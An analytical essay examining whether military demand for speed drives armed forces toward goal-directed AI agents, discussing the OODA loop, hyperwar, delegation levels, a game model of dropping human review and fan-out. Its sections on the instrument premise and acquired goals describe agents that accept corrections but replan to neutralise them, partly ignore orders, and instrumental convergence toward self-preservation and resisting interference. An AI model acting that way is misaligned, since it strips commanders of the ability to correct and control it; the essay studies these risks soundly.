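# Military demand for speed and autonomy as a pressure towards agentic AI

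## The claim and the terms it depends on

Armed forces have run some air defences automatically since at least the 1980s. More recently, they have begun to buy AI systems that search intelligence, draft plans and recommend action. Some strategists argue that combat and cyber operations are becoming too fast for people to direct. On this view, commanders will have to leave more decisions to machines and end up handing over whole objectives instead of single actions. Military demand would then favour agentic AI, meaning systems that receive a goal and work out for themselves how to reach it.

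Speed and goal-directedness are different things. The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that US warships carry as a last defence against missiles, is an example of speed. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15*, it automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages a target, then assesses whether the target has been destroyed. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, describes weapons of this kind as built to respond faster than humans can to threats seconds from impact.

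A hypothetical AI agent has orders to keep a supply route open for a week. When a bridge goes down on Tuesday, the agent sends the convoys another way, requests drone surveillance of the detour and moves fuel forward to cover the longer drive. The detour floods on Thursday, and the agent changes the plan again. None of these steps needs split-second reactions, but nobody specified them in advance. The gun is much faster than this agent but much less goal-directed, so a navy's need for the gun does not show that anyone needs the agent.

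### The decision loop and the horizon

Arguments about speed usually start from the decision loop, the cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Military writers often call it the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a term from the US Air Force officer John Boyd, who held that the side completing the cycle faster gains an advantage. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) points out that the loop describes a single decision-maker. It leaves out how headquarters at different levels deal with one another and who has authorised whom to decide, so it cannot by itself describe delegation, which is a matter of authorisation.

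Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) uses the usual terms for the human role. With a human *in the loop*, a weapon fires only on a person's command. With a human *on the loop*, it acts under the supervision of an operator who can override it. With a human *out of the loop*, it needs no human input. These terms describe the operator's formal role, and an operator may have very little power in practice. Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited.

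A further measure is the *horizon*, which is how long, or for how many steps, a system acts before a person next makes a decision. A horizon can be long in time but short in steps. A ship's gun left in automatic mode overnight has a horizon of hours, but it only waits to repeat one short sequence. The supply-route agent might take a hundred steps in the same hours, each depending on the last. The number of dependent steps is a better guide to goal-directedness than the time. It also affects predictability because, as Richard and colleagues explain, variation early in such a chain carries forward and can change the outcome, even when the starting inputs are identical.

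### Four levels of delegation

How much a commander hands over falls into four levels.

1. A fixed response. The machine performs a programmed action when a programmed condition occurs. The Phalanx belongs here. Human Rights Watch classes such weapons as automatic, not autonomous, following the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who reserves "autonomous" for machines that operate in open and unstructured surroundings.
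2. Choices within one task. A person sets the task and the machine settles the details. A guided munition that picks its own target from several after launch is an example.
3. A plan for human approval. The machine works out what to do and a person accepts or rejects it. In June 2026 the US defence department, now styled the Department of War, launched a system of this kind. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The agents do not select or strike targets on their own.
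4. An objective pursued over many steps. The machine plans, acts, looks at the result and plans again, with no approval in between. The supply-route agent belongs here.

The engineering gap between levels 3 and 4 can be small. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design for the Brazilian armed forces that would do much of the supply-route agent's work. One of its agents would query maps, weather forecasts and reports of risk areas, then propose resupply routes with the advantages and risks of each. A human would have to approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems. Without that approval step, and with the output connected to the convoys, much the same software would be working at level 4.

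It may often be a programmer who decides whether the gate stays. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) use "delegated-autonomy boundary" for the decisions about what a system may do, under what graduated authority, with what oversight, and how control returns to people. They complain that developers bury these decisions in prompts, tool definitions and runtime policies. An armed force could therefore move up a level without any senior officer having chosen to.

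Human approval also covers fewer decisions than it seems to. In one of Richard and colleagues' illustrative scenarios, a planning agent keeps its history between sessions and shifts its planning focus as the situation changes, without waiting for direction. The commander still rules on each plan, but by then the agent has chosen which problems to work on and which options to develop.

### Degrees of agency

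A *goal-directed system* (here also called agentic AI or an AI agent) receives an objective, chooses its own steps towards it and changes them when circumstances change. Systems fit that description to different degrees. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) breaks agency into four dimensions and grades each from 0 to 5. The paper does not grade weapons, but its scales fit the two machines roughly as follows.

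| Dimension | What it measures | Ship's gun | Supply-route agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Capacity to act without outside direction | One automated task, which the crew switches on | Most tasks for a week, within set limits |
| Efficacy | Causal impact, and how much the affected environment matters | Narrow but physical: it destroys missiles and aircraft | Indirect if people carry out its plans, physical if it steers uncrewed trucks |
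| Goal complexity | How many subgoals the system must balance and put in order | One goal, pursued directly | Many subgoals that compete for vehicles, fuel and time |
| Generality | Range of tasks and domains | A single speciality | Several related kinds of work |

The widest gap is in goal complexity, and the claim about agentic AI depends on that dimension. Goal complexity is easy to confuse with skill. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo, the program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, only 2 for goal complexity because it pursued a single goal, however long the sequence of moves. They give a Waymo driverless car 4 because it has to balance safety, speed and comfort while planning a route and obeying traffic rules, but only 2 for generality. A military system could therefore be strongly goal-directed without resembling a general-purpose chatbot.

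They suggest using the length of the plan a task requires as a practical proxy for goal complexity, with typical human effort as the baseline. This is close to a horizon counted in steps. They also stress that a system's profile can change, since adding tools, memory or access to outside services can raise several scores at once without changing the underlying model.

### Four links in the argument

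The claim has four steps. The faster side wins because deciding sooner gives it what planners call decision advantage. People are too slow to keep up, so commanders delegate decisions to machines. They give the machines objectives to pursue rather than fixed responses to carry out. The extreme case is what the retired US general John Allen and the technologist Amir Husain named *hyperwar*, in which humans make almost none of the decisions.

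Evidence for one link does not support the next, although it is often used as if it did. Speed may win battles while people are still quick enough to make most of the decisions, since they have only seconds to respond to a missile but days to plan a campaign. Even where people are too slow, commanders may refuse to delegate. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that US officers strongly believe humans should stay in the loop, although official policy does not require it. Scharre expects strong competitive pressure to remove humans from the loop in at least some situations, but also thinks armed forces have choices about how they use the technology.

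The least secure step in the argument is from delegating tasks to machines to giving them objectives. The Phalanx is good evidence that people are too slow for one task and that navies will delegate it. The US Navy first installed the gun on a ship in 1980, and later models could also engage small boats, artillery and helicopters. In this case, more than four decades of delegation for the sake of speed have improved how the gun reacts, but it still does not plan.

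Scharre's picture of future war comes closer to connecting the two. In it, swarms of drones fight along an entire front while commanders watch like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general guidance but not to intervene in real time. If people supply only guidance, something in the machines has to maintain the objective between instructions. But Scharre puts this several decades away, and a swarm following fairly simple rules might also fit the description.

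Commanders may also hand objectives to machines for reasons other than speed. Scharre observes that nobody could give individual orders to 10,000 soldiers, and a swarm of 10,000 drones poses the same problem however fast the fighting is. According to Human Rights Watch, armed forces valued automated weapons because they need fewer people, keep soldiers out of danger and can respond faster. If an army delegates an objective because it is short of staff, that supports the prediction about agentic AI but isn't evidence that speed is the cause.

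### The instrument premise

Much thinking about military AI assumes that the machine is a tool that may fail or be misused but pursues no objective of its own. This assumption can be called the *instrument premise*. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US directive, is close to an official statement of it. One of the directive's stated purposes is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". Its remedies include realistic testing, protection against tampering and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Its list of possible causes of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, as Human Rights Watch (2023) notes in a review of the directive.

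The premise is correct for a ship's gun. If a Phalanx fires at the wrong aircraft, either it has malfunctioned or its crew has made a mistake. The directive also requires that operators be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. This requirement is broad enough to cover a machine pursuing the wrong objective. But the directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so it excludes an unarmed supply-route agent, even though that agent is much more goal-directed than the Phalanx.

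*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) disputes the premise, arguing that an agent built on a language model can misinterpret an instruction, which a drone that follows waypoints cannot do. Sahoo lists six such failures of control. For example, an agent may read an ambiguous order differently from the officer who gave it, accept a correction but then replan so that little changes, or hold to its own assessment of the evidence against the operator's. In the paper's worked example, an enemy feeds false sensor data to eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing, and the commander tells them to disregard the supposed target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere.

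Sahoo invented that episode to illustrate a framework, so it is not a finding about any real drone. The six failures also do not count equally against the premise. An agent that misreads an order is still a tool, although an unusually confusing one. It is harder to describe an agent that way when its replanning neutralises a correction, because its behaviour keeps serving an aim that the commander has withdrawn.

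Observers may not be able to tell which kind they have. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that reorders priorities across several headquarters. The agent may have responded properly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and its output looks the same either way.

### Assigned goals and acquired goals

"Keep the route open" is an assigned goal because a commander chose it and can withdraw it. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI are mostly concerned with acquired goals. A system might acquire a goal by learning in training to pursue something its developers didn't intend, or by adopting it as a means to another goal.

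Adopting subgoals is a normal and necessary part of pursuing an objective. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and arranges goals in a hierarchy where lower ones serve higher ones. Repairing a bridge, for example, serves the goal of keeping a route open. Control suffers when a lower goal stops fitting the goals above or beside it, as when the agent holds on to trucks that another sector needs more. The worrying extension is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that for almost any objective, a sufficiently goal-directed agent will tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because all of these help it achieve the objective, and it can't keep a route open if it has been switched off.

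There is some evidence that real systems behave like this, but it is limited. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies covering eight relevant properties, including self-preservation and strategic deception. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that reflects the strength and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. No study was sound enough to support a stronger positive verdict, mainly because behaviour in artificial test settings is a poor guide to behaviour in deployment. The assessment covers systems available up to mid-2025, which newer models have since surpassed.

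Uuk and colleagues concentrate on *active* loss of control, in which systems work against human oversight. They set aside the *passive* kind, in which people hand over important decisions under competitive pressure until effective oversight becomes impractical. The military claim begins with the passive kind. It also matters to people who fear the active kind, because armed forces would be selecting for planning, memory, persistence and access to tools, which would help a system pursue a goal nobody assigned just as much as they help it pursue the commander's. Instrumental convergence does not apply to a Phalanx, which makes no plans that self-preservation could serve. It might apply to a system that armed forces chose because it holds to an objective through a week of setbacks.

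Armed forces also select for obedience, which is a serious objection to the claim. Commanders don't want an agent that ignores orders, so procurement ought to weed out systems with aims of their own. How far it does so depends on whether testers can spot those systems, which is difficult because it is hard to tell whether a system acted on its own initiative or misread its orders.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

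Official documents show what a ministry wants to buy and what its rules allow, but they are weak evidence of what a unit does in combat. Trials show that a system can do a job under the conditions of the trial. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that agents weaken eight assumptions such testing relies on, for example that the objective stays fixed from design to execution. They inferred this from the properties of agents and the testing methods, without running experiments, but it is reason enough to be cautious about assuming that trial results will hold in the field.

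Simulated crises show how models choose when researchers give them the authority to choose, but not whether any government would give them that authority. Stock-market crashes are real cases of automated systems reacting to one another. They serve as a model for *flash war*, the rapid and unintended escalation that might follow if weapons reacted to one another in the same way. Markets, though, have circuit breakers that halt trading, and Scharre sees no good equivalent in war. Cyber operations involve real opponents and machine speed, mostly without the physical dangers that make commanders hesitate over weapons. Combat is the hardest test of what armed forces will delegate, but a combat case bears on the whole chain only if the record shows what commanders handed over, for how long, and whether speed was the reason.

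## The argument that speed forces delegation

The belief that the faster side wins is much older than military AI. Strategists usually take it from John Boyd, a fighter instructor who worked out the decision loop in a series of briefings between 1976 and 1996. HCSS's *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025), a policy note from a think tank in The Hague, places the loop among the most widely cited and most debated ideas in modern military thought. People who want to delegate more to machines and their critics both appeal to Boyd, so it matters what he thought speed was for.

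### Why the faster side should win

*The Essence of Strategy* (Richards, 2017) reproduces many of Boyd's charts. In one of them, Boyd advises commanders to operate at a "faster tempo or rhythm" than their adversaries or, better still, to get inside the adversary's loop. He reasons that a force that keeps changing the situation looks unpredictable, and its enemies can no longer form a mental picture that fits what is happening, so they fall into confusion and disorder. Suppose a defending general needs two hours to hear of an attack, understand it and send reserves. An attacker who changes direction every hour will have moved on each time the reserves arrive, and after a few rounds the general may stop believing the reports.

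Boyd saw the same pattern in dogfights between American F-86s and MiG-15s over Korea, in the Israeli raid on Entebbe in 1976 and in the German attack on France in 1940. But tempo did not always decide the result. A chart in the same collection lists twelve Blitzkrieg campaigns that succeeded and five that failed, including Russia in the winter of 1941–42 and the Ardennes in 1944–45. Speed was also combined with other advantages. In Boyd's account of the Mongol invasion of Khwarazm in 1219–20, the outnumbered attackers had better mobility, but also better intelligence, communications and leadership, and a talent for propaganda and terror.

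Some current writing on AI takes mainly the idea of tempo from Boyd. A commentary from RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, summarises his work largely in terms of speed. It then asks whether AI could make responses nearly instant and so be the key to "decision dominance".

Several students of Boyd think orientation, the step in which a commander interprets events, matters more than tempo. *Speed versus Quickness*, an essay on a website about Boyd's ideas, describes a contest in which side B goes round the loop faster than side A but has misunderstood the situation. B's quick but misdirected actions help A, which holds the initiative despite its slower loop. The essay allows that B's speed might rescue it if A fails to press the advantage. *Shaping and Adapting*, a thesis by Tremblay, a US Marine Corps major, complains of a growing emphasis on absolute speed and efficiency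 at the expense of relative speed and effectiveness. The Boyd scholar Frans Osinga, in a passage that *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* reproduces, writes that a side needs only to create an initial advantage and stop its opponent from compensating for it. If he is right, going faster adds nothing beyond a certain point.

These readings weaken the case for taking people out of the loop but leave the case for military AI mostly intact. Software that sorts intelligence and detects feints improves orientation, and a commander can use it while still making the decision. In a 1987 briefing on command and control, Boyd criticised the American habit of responding to failures with larger and more centralised command systems, and proposed an alternative built on "the implicit nature of human beings" (quoted in Spinuzzi, 2015).

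It is also unclear whether Boyd's mechanism would still work when machines face machines, because software doesn't panic. An enemy can deceive software, though, and a faster system will act on false information sooner.

### What the machines would decide

Allen and Husain went much further than Boyd in "On Hyperwar", a 2017 article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute, and later in a book. In *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting to the reality*, an extract from the book, they expect response times to fall close to zero once human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the loop. People would give broad instructions, and machines would plan, carry out the plan and adapt it, making thousands of decisions with no further input. This is level 4 delegation, in which a machine pursues an objective over many steps.

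Husain and Allen give reasons beyond reaction time. Human commanders tire, and each can attend to only so many decisions, whereas anyone can copy software cheaply, so they foresee an effectively infinite supply of tactical, operational and strategic decision-making. They also expect machines to coordinate forces better, assembling scattered sensors and weapons for a strike and then dispersing them. A small force can beat a larger one if it gathers at the right point before the enemy can reinforce. Finally, a drone that carries its own software does not depend on a radio link. Signal delay makes remotely piloted drones a poor choice for high-speed air combat, and jamming can cut them off, which would be a reason to delegate even in a slow war.

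In *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, Husain (2021) gives a more concrete example of a machine commanding a battle. The machine divides the battlefield into cells of space and time, calculates the balance of forces in each one, and looks for the plan that inflicts the most damage with the least movement and loss. Husain argues that no human commander could process thousands of these calculations as they change. The example assumes that sensors correctly report what is in each cell and that the aim of the battle is a quantity a machine can maximise.

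Allen and Husain leave more room for people than their definition suggests. In a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, they attributed hyperwar's speed to AI that analyzes intelligence and supports commanders, and said that autonomous weapons alone do not define it. They left open what part humans would play in decisions, and whether campaigns in which a force loses machines instead of soldiers would stay contained. In a 2017 interview with the news outlet Fifth Domain, Husain thought that pulling the trigger might still need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict, and said that the choice to start a war rests with people. He warned that reducing human control too far, too soon, puts safety and transparency at risk, while keeping too much leaves a force vulnerable to enemies that decide faster, but he offered no way to find the balance.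 Hyperwar is a forecast, and both men had a commercial stake in it. Husain founded the AI company SparkCognition, whose press published the book, and Allen sat on its board.

Some thinkers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) came to a similar idea, partly in response to AlphaGo's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a survey of openly available Chinese-language writing, reported that the match had drawn strong interest in the PLA, which held high-level seminars on it. These thinkers expected a battlefield *singularity*, a point at which AI would speed up decisions and operations so much that the human mind could not keep pace. They expected intelligent machines to become the main fighters, while people would remain planners, administrators and commanders, keeping ultimate authority on the loop without taking part in each decision.

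It is hard to see how commanders could use their authority to intervene in fighting they cannot follow. They would not know when to step in, so in practice they would set limits beforehand and review the results afterwards.

Kania was cautious about how far the PLA would take the idea and thought a move to full autonomy unlikely in the near future. The PLA had no coherent, agreed theory of AI in war and apparently no formal AI strategy. Its habit of concentrating authority at the top could encourage or discourage autonomy, since leaders who distrust their subordinates might prefer a machine or might be just as reluctant to let a machine decide. Seven years later, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) still saw no sign of meaningful AI-enabled autonomy in the PLA's weapons (*How AI is changing warfare*, CNAS, 2024). *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul,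 2026) examines a rapid Chinese push to bring AI into military modernisation. Commanders could still keep firm control of decisions during such a push.

American theorists of decision advantage now want control over the opponent's choices as well as speed. Annett (2026), a research fellow at the US National Defense University, argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that differences in the ability to decide, and to decide quickly, will be decisive. A force gains the advantage by filtering information, ranking options and committing sooner, which narrows what its adversary can still do and leaves less opportunity for political intervention. Annett holds that the combined tempo of operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace is already too fast for unaided human thinking.

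Annett nevertheless wants people to keep authority and adjust how they use it as conditions change. They would approve actions where legal clarity and control of escalation matter most, and supervise where the machine's tempo matters most. A person "near the loop" would influence the system's framing of problems, its thresholds and its intent. Annett does not say who decides when to switch between these arrangements, or what should trigger the switch. If events are too fast for a commander to approve a strike, they may also be too fast for the commander to notice that approval is no longer practical. Somebody would then have to write the switching rule in advance. Annett also recommends that the Pentagon develop ways to measure decision quality. Until it has them, the claim that better decision-making of this kind wins wars will be difficult to test.

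### The speed race as a game

The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* makes the competitive argument for delegation. It supports having people make most military decisions, and says they add real value in planning, intelligence analysis and logistics. It makes an exception for decisions where the difference in speed between attack and defence is becoming the deciding factor. In those cases, a rival may let a machine run the whole decision loop without human approval, and any military that still requires approval will be slower.

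A simple game with illustrative numbers shows when this argument holds. Two rival armed forces each choose whether to keep or drop human review of a machine's decisions. If both keep it, each scores 3. If only one drops it, that side gains from its speed and scores 4, while the slower side scores 1. If both drop it, neither gains a speed advantage and both have less time to settle a crisis, so each scores 2. Any side that drops review also loses *c* points, the expected damage from mistakes that a reviewer would have caught. Each cell below gives the first side's score, then its rival's.

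| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| First side keeps review | 3, 3 | 1, 4 − c |
| First side drops review | 4 − c, 1 | 2 − c, 2 − c |

If the rival keeps review, the first side gets 4 − c by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If the rival drops review, the first side gets 2 − c by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. Either way, dropping review is better only when c is below 1. With c at 0.5, both sides drop review and score 1.5, half of what they would have scored if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and speed "forces" delegation here in the sense that each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. With c at 1.5, both sides keep review without a treaty.

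Each side decides whether to keep review based on the loss it expects from accidents. Suppose an armed force believes that dropping review carries a one in ten chance of an accident with a loss of 8. Then c is 0.8, and the force drops review. If further testing raises the estimated chance to three in twenty, c becomes 1.2, and the force keeps review. An overconfident contractor's estimate could therefore determine the decision as easily as the actual risk. Each side also ignores whatever harm its accidents do to the other, and cannot protect itself from the other's accidents by keeping its own review.

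The single threshold at 1 depends on these particular numbers. Suppose that being the slower side is a disaster, worth 0 instead of 1, and that c is 1.5. Each side then does better by matching its rival, keeping review if the rival keeps it (3 versus 2.5) and dropping it if the rival drops it (0.5 versus 0). Fear that the rival might drop review could be enough to make both sides delegate.

Reassurance would help in that version of the game, but it is hard to give because a human approval step may be a software setting that outsiders cannot see. Ved Shinde, in the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026), retells a related thought experiment by the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, in which the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 carry weapons that fire automatically on any Soviet ship breaking the blockade. The weapons might have deterred a crossing,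 but only if Moscow believed they were automatic, and it might have suspected a bluff. A promise to keep human review would likewise work only if rivals believed it. Rivals who face each other repeatedly could threaten to drop review if the other side does, but they would need a way to detect that it had.

The game also models review as a single choice for a whole armed force. In practice, the gain from speed and the harm from accidents vary by task, so a force might drop review for missile defence but keep it for planning a campaign.

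### When deciding is the bottleneck

The score of 4 is based on the assumption that a force becomes much faster when it drops review, but often it would not. Suppose a strike takes 60 minutes from the first sighting of the target to impact, and planning takes up 15 of them. Instant planning would cut the strike to 45 minutes, making it 60/45, or 1.33, times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If planning is a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole operation becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast, and the speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − p). In this example *p* is 0.25, so software that plans ten times as fast as a human staff makes the strike 1.29 times as fast, and infinitely fast software would save only another 90 seconds.

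Removing the human reviewer saves less time than automating the planning. If software drafts the plan almost instantly and an officer spends five minutes checking it, the strike takes about 50 minutes with the officer and 45 without. Keeping the officer therefore preserves two-thirds of the time that full automation would save.

Physics, supply and politics also limit how fast a military can act. A missile with a flight time of twenty minutes takes twenty minutes whether a person or a machine ordered the launch. Fuel and ammunition move only as fast as the trucks and ships that carry them, and a government may need days to consult its allies. For the defender, however, the missile's flight time is a deadline. A person may be able to decide what to do in twenty minutes, but not in the few seconds that a Phalanx has to respond.

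Advocates of delegation can reply that human review may become the bottleneck as other steps get faster. If armed drones are already circling overhead, the other 45 minutes might shrink to five. The officer's five-minute check would then take up half the operation, and removing it would double the speed. The Cipher Brief's argument depends on situations like this, in which the human is "the limitation".

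They can also argue that faster planning allows more strikes. A staff that needs 15 minutes for each plan produces four an hour, however fast its missiles fly. If there are forty targets an hour and enough weapons to hit them, instant planning would increase the number of strikes tenfold. This is probably the better defence of Husain's battlefield of cells. But it depends on a shortage of planners, which an army could partly fix by training more of them.

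### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) draws on economics to argue that AI will make people more important in war. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, where prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank. When a good becomes cheaper, the goods used with it become more valuable, so cheaper prediction raises the value of the reliable data and clear judgement about what outcomes are worth that it needs. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a plain-language account of the study in The National Interest, gives the example of an AI that may predict rain, while a person has to decide whether the risk of getting wet is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella.

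An earlier version of the argument, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), explains when a machine can replace a person. If people can define the exact conditions for each action in advance, one human judgement can cover many cases. Whether this works also depends on the data, and the two factors together give four kinds of task.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
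| Clear judgement | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon mistakes its target |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Military operations usually involve poor data and difficult judgements, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a greater need for human judgement, even among junior ranks. In their account, industrial machinery automated movement and firepower, digital networks automated information gathering, and AI is now automating the interpretation of that information. The earlier substitutions strained other parts of the loop and often created more human work there. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect that if AI becomes good at solving one problem, a clever adversary will change the problem, poison the data or try to divide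 the alliance behind the machines. Wars between such forces might be long and indecisive, nearly the opposite of hyperwar.

This is a strong objection to the idea that AI will replace people throughout the loop, but a weaker one to delegation in the fastest engagements. The Phalanx meets their conditions for automation because its designers and crew can decide in advance what it should shoot at. Even if human judgement becomes more valuable, it may not be available in time during a ten-second exchange, so a commander has to make the judgement beforehand or do without it.

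Their account also treats AI mainly as a machine for prediction, which was a fair description in 2020. The Department of War's agent network also chooses which options commanders see, which already involves some judgement about what matters. Johnson (2022), who is more sceptical about machines, argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that AI cannot reliably complement, let alone replace, human understanding of the strategic environment, and that dependence on AI will make human involvement more important.

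The tasks that are easiest to automate are often not the ones where speed matters most. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect full automation to be most likely in logistics and administration, where seconds rarely count. The Cipher Brief argues for delegation in fast engagements, but lists logistics among the areas where people add value. Keeping a supply route open is a good candidate for automation because the goal is clear and supply data are fairly plentiful, but speed is a poor reason to delegate it to an agent.

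### Whether a machine could command

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, object that war demands abduction, that machine learning relies on induction, and that more data or computing power cannot turn induction into abduction. Induction generalises from past cases, as when a system trained on thousands of pictures of tanks recognises another one. Abduction starts from a surprising fact and looks for the best explanation for it. A commander who finds a bridge unguarded has to work out whether the enemy has retreated, made a mistake or set a trap, and past cases may not help. Hunter and Bowen apply their objection to both tactical and strategic command.

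US Marine Corps doctrine similarly holds that a military decision is "not merely a mathematical computation" and also needs the creative ability to devise a practical solution. But *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, which quotes the doctrine, accepts that the search for fast and accurate options might lead machines to replace people in many critical phases of decision-making.

The argument from logic is dated in one respect. Hunter and Bowen submitted their article in November 2022 and were writing about narrow AI. In a note, they treat general AI as science fiction and cite a former insider's claim that no known research programme could lead to it. General-purpose models have since gone well beyond the narrow systems they had in mind, and AI agents can propose an explanation, test it and revise it. A commander would care more about whether the explanations are right than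 about whether this process counts as abduction. A better version of the objection might be that war gives a system few reliable chances to check its explanations, because the enemy is trying to mislead it and the next war may not resemble the last.

Even if Hunter and Bowen are right about command, armed forces may not keep it in human hands. Hunter and Bowen say that many defence and government leaders misunderstand both AI and war. Leaders who overrate AI will underestimate the expected harm from accidents, which in the game makes them more likely to drop human review.

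Shinde, writing for the Lowy Institute, thinks enthusiasts for speed overlook deterrence. US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth has praised Elon Musk's instruction to "accelerate like hell", but Shinde argues that deterrence depends on people who can see a crisis from the opponent's side and step back. That takes time, which a flash war would not allow. According to Annett, a force constrains its adversary partly by reducing the opportunity for political intervention. But both governments may need that opportunity in a crisis, and a force that takes it from the enemy may also take it from its own leaders.

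## The argument that delegation favours goal-directed systems

When a commander takes people out of a decision, a fixed rule can replace them. Delegation therefore favours agentic AI only if armed forces have a reason to choose a machine that pursues an objective instead. Speed is a poor reason, because a rule usually responds faster.

### Why the quickest responses are rules

Suppose a missile is ten seconds from a ship. A rule that fires at any object on a collision course might take a computer a hundredth of a second to apply. A planning system that considers five actions at each of four steps has 5⁴, or 625, sequences to compare. At a hundredth of a second each, that takes more than six of the ten seconds. A faster computer would shorten the delay, but the rule would still finish first.

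Designers can also do the planning in advance. A program might practise against millions of simulated attacks until it has a good response to each kind, and the ship would then carry only the trained responses. The system might react cleverly as well as quickly, but it would still make choices only within one short engagement.

*Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, lists six problems that autonomy can ease, only one of which is the need for rapid decisions. The others are large or varied data, intermittent communications, complex coordination, dangerous missions and long endurance. A three-month undersea patrol could involve all five without requiring quick decisions.

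Speed matters more when the enemy also changes tactics. If tactics change every hour and a staff needs a day to rewrite the machine's rules, running the old rules faster will not help, and the machine has to adapt by itself. The need to adapt comes from the changes in tactics, however, and an enemy who never changed them could be fast without creating that need.

### What lengthens the horizon

A drone that loses radio contact can return home, wait for the link to come back, carry on with its last order, or look for another way to achieve its objective. Only the last of these needs a goal-directed system. Under the 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost contact was not to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. Such rules are a disadvantage when the enemy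 is jamming, because jamming alone can defeat a drone that goes home whenever it loses contact.

How far a mission calls for a goal-directed system depends on how long the system is out of contact and what can change in that time. A strike drone that loses its link two minutes from the target only needs to keep tracking what a person chose. Radio travels poorly through seawater, so an undersea vehicle may be out of contact for much longer. The Defense Science Board imagines networks of mines and undersea vehicles that blockade a stretch of sea while distinguishing fishing boats from warships. Mines that only wait and classify what passes are repeating one task, but mines that also moved to cover gaps, saved their batteries and responded to minesweepers would be pursuing an objective over many steps.

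Adaptive opponents are another reason to delegate more. The board observes that companies can often simplify the environments where their machines work, such as warehouses, and rarely face an intelligent adversary. Armed forces usually have neither advantage. If a convoy always takes the same detour when a bridge is down, an enemy who learns the rule can destroy the bridge and mine the detour.

Liikola and Blomvall (2025), in *Beyond Linear Planning*, extend this reasoning to whole campaigns. The two officers, who draw on Finland's experience in the Winter War, argue that static plans require staffs to predict an enemy's actions far in advance, and that fast-changing conditions in Afghanistan and Iraq made such planning fail. They want groups of AI agents to keep revising plans alongside human planners, so that objectives become "fluid constructs" instead of fixed endpoints. This goes beyond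 delegating the means, because the system would help set the objectives it pursues. But they propose this way of working without testing it, and a staff could meet the need for continual replanning by approving a stream of machine-made plans for as long as communications lasted.

Some tasks are also too varied to script. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts matter to a convoy, such as whether a bridge is standing or a depot has fuel. These facts can combine in 1,024 ways. If the convoy makes decisions at three points and the facts can change between them, there are 1,024³, or about a billion, possible histories. Many call for the same response, so a good rulebook would be far shorter, but its author would have to know beforehand which differences matter. A planner needs only the objective, the available actions and a model of what each action does, and it works out a response when the situation arises.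 This is probably the best engineering reason for delegating an objective, but it also means that nobody has examined the response in advance.

### One operator and a hundred drones

Staffing creates a similar pressure even in a slow war with perfect radio links. Researchers who study how people work with robots use the term *fan-out* for the number of robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), proposed a simple equation for it:

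fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot keeps making progress after an instruction, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with the robot. If each drone has an activity time of five minutes and an interaction time of 30 seconds, one operator can run 300 ÷ 30 = 10 drones. For one operator to run 100 drones, each drone has to act alone for 100 × 30 seconds, or 50 minutes.

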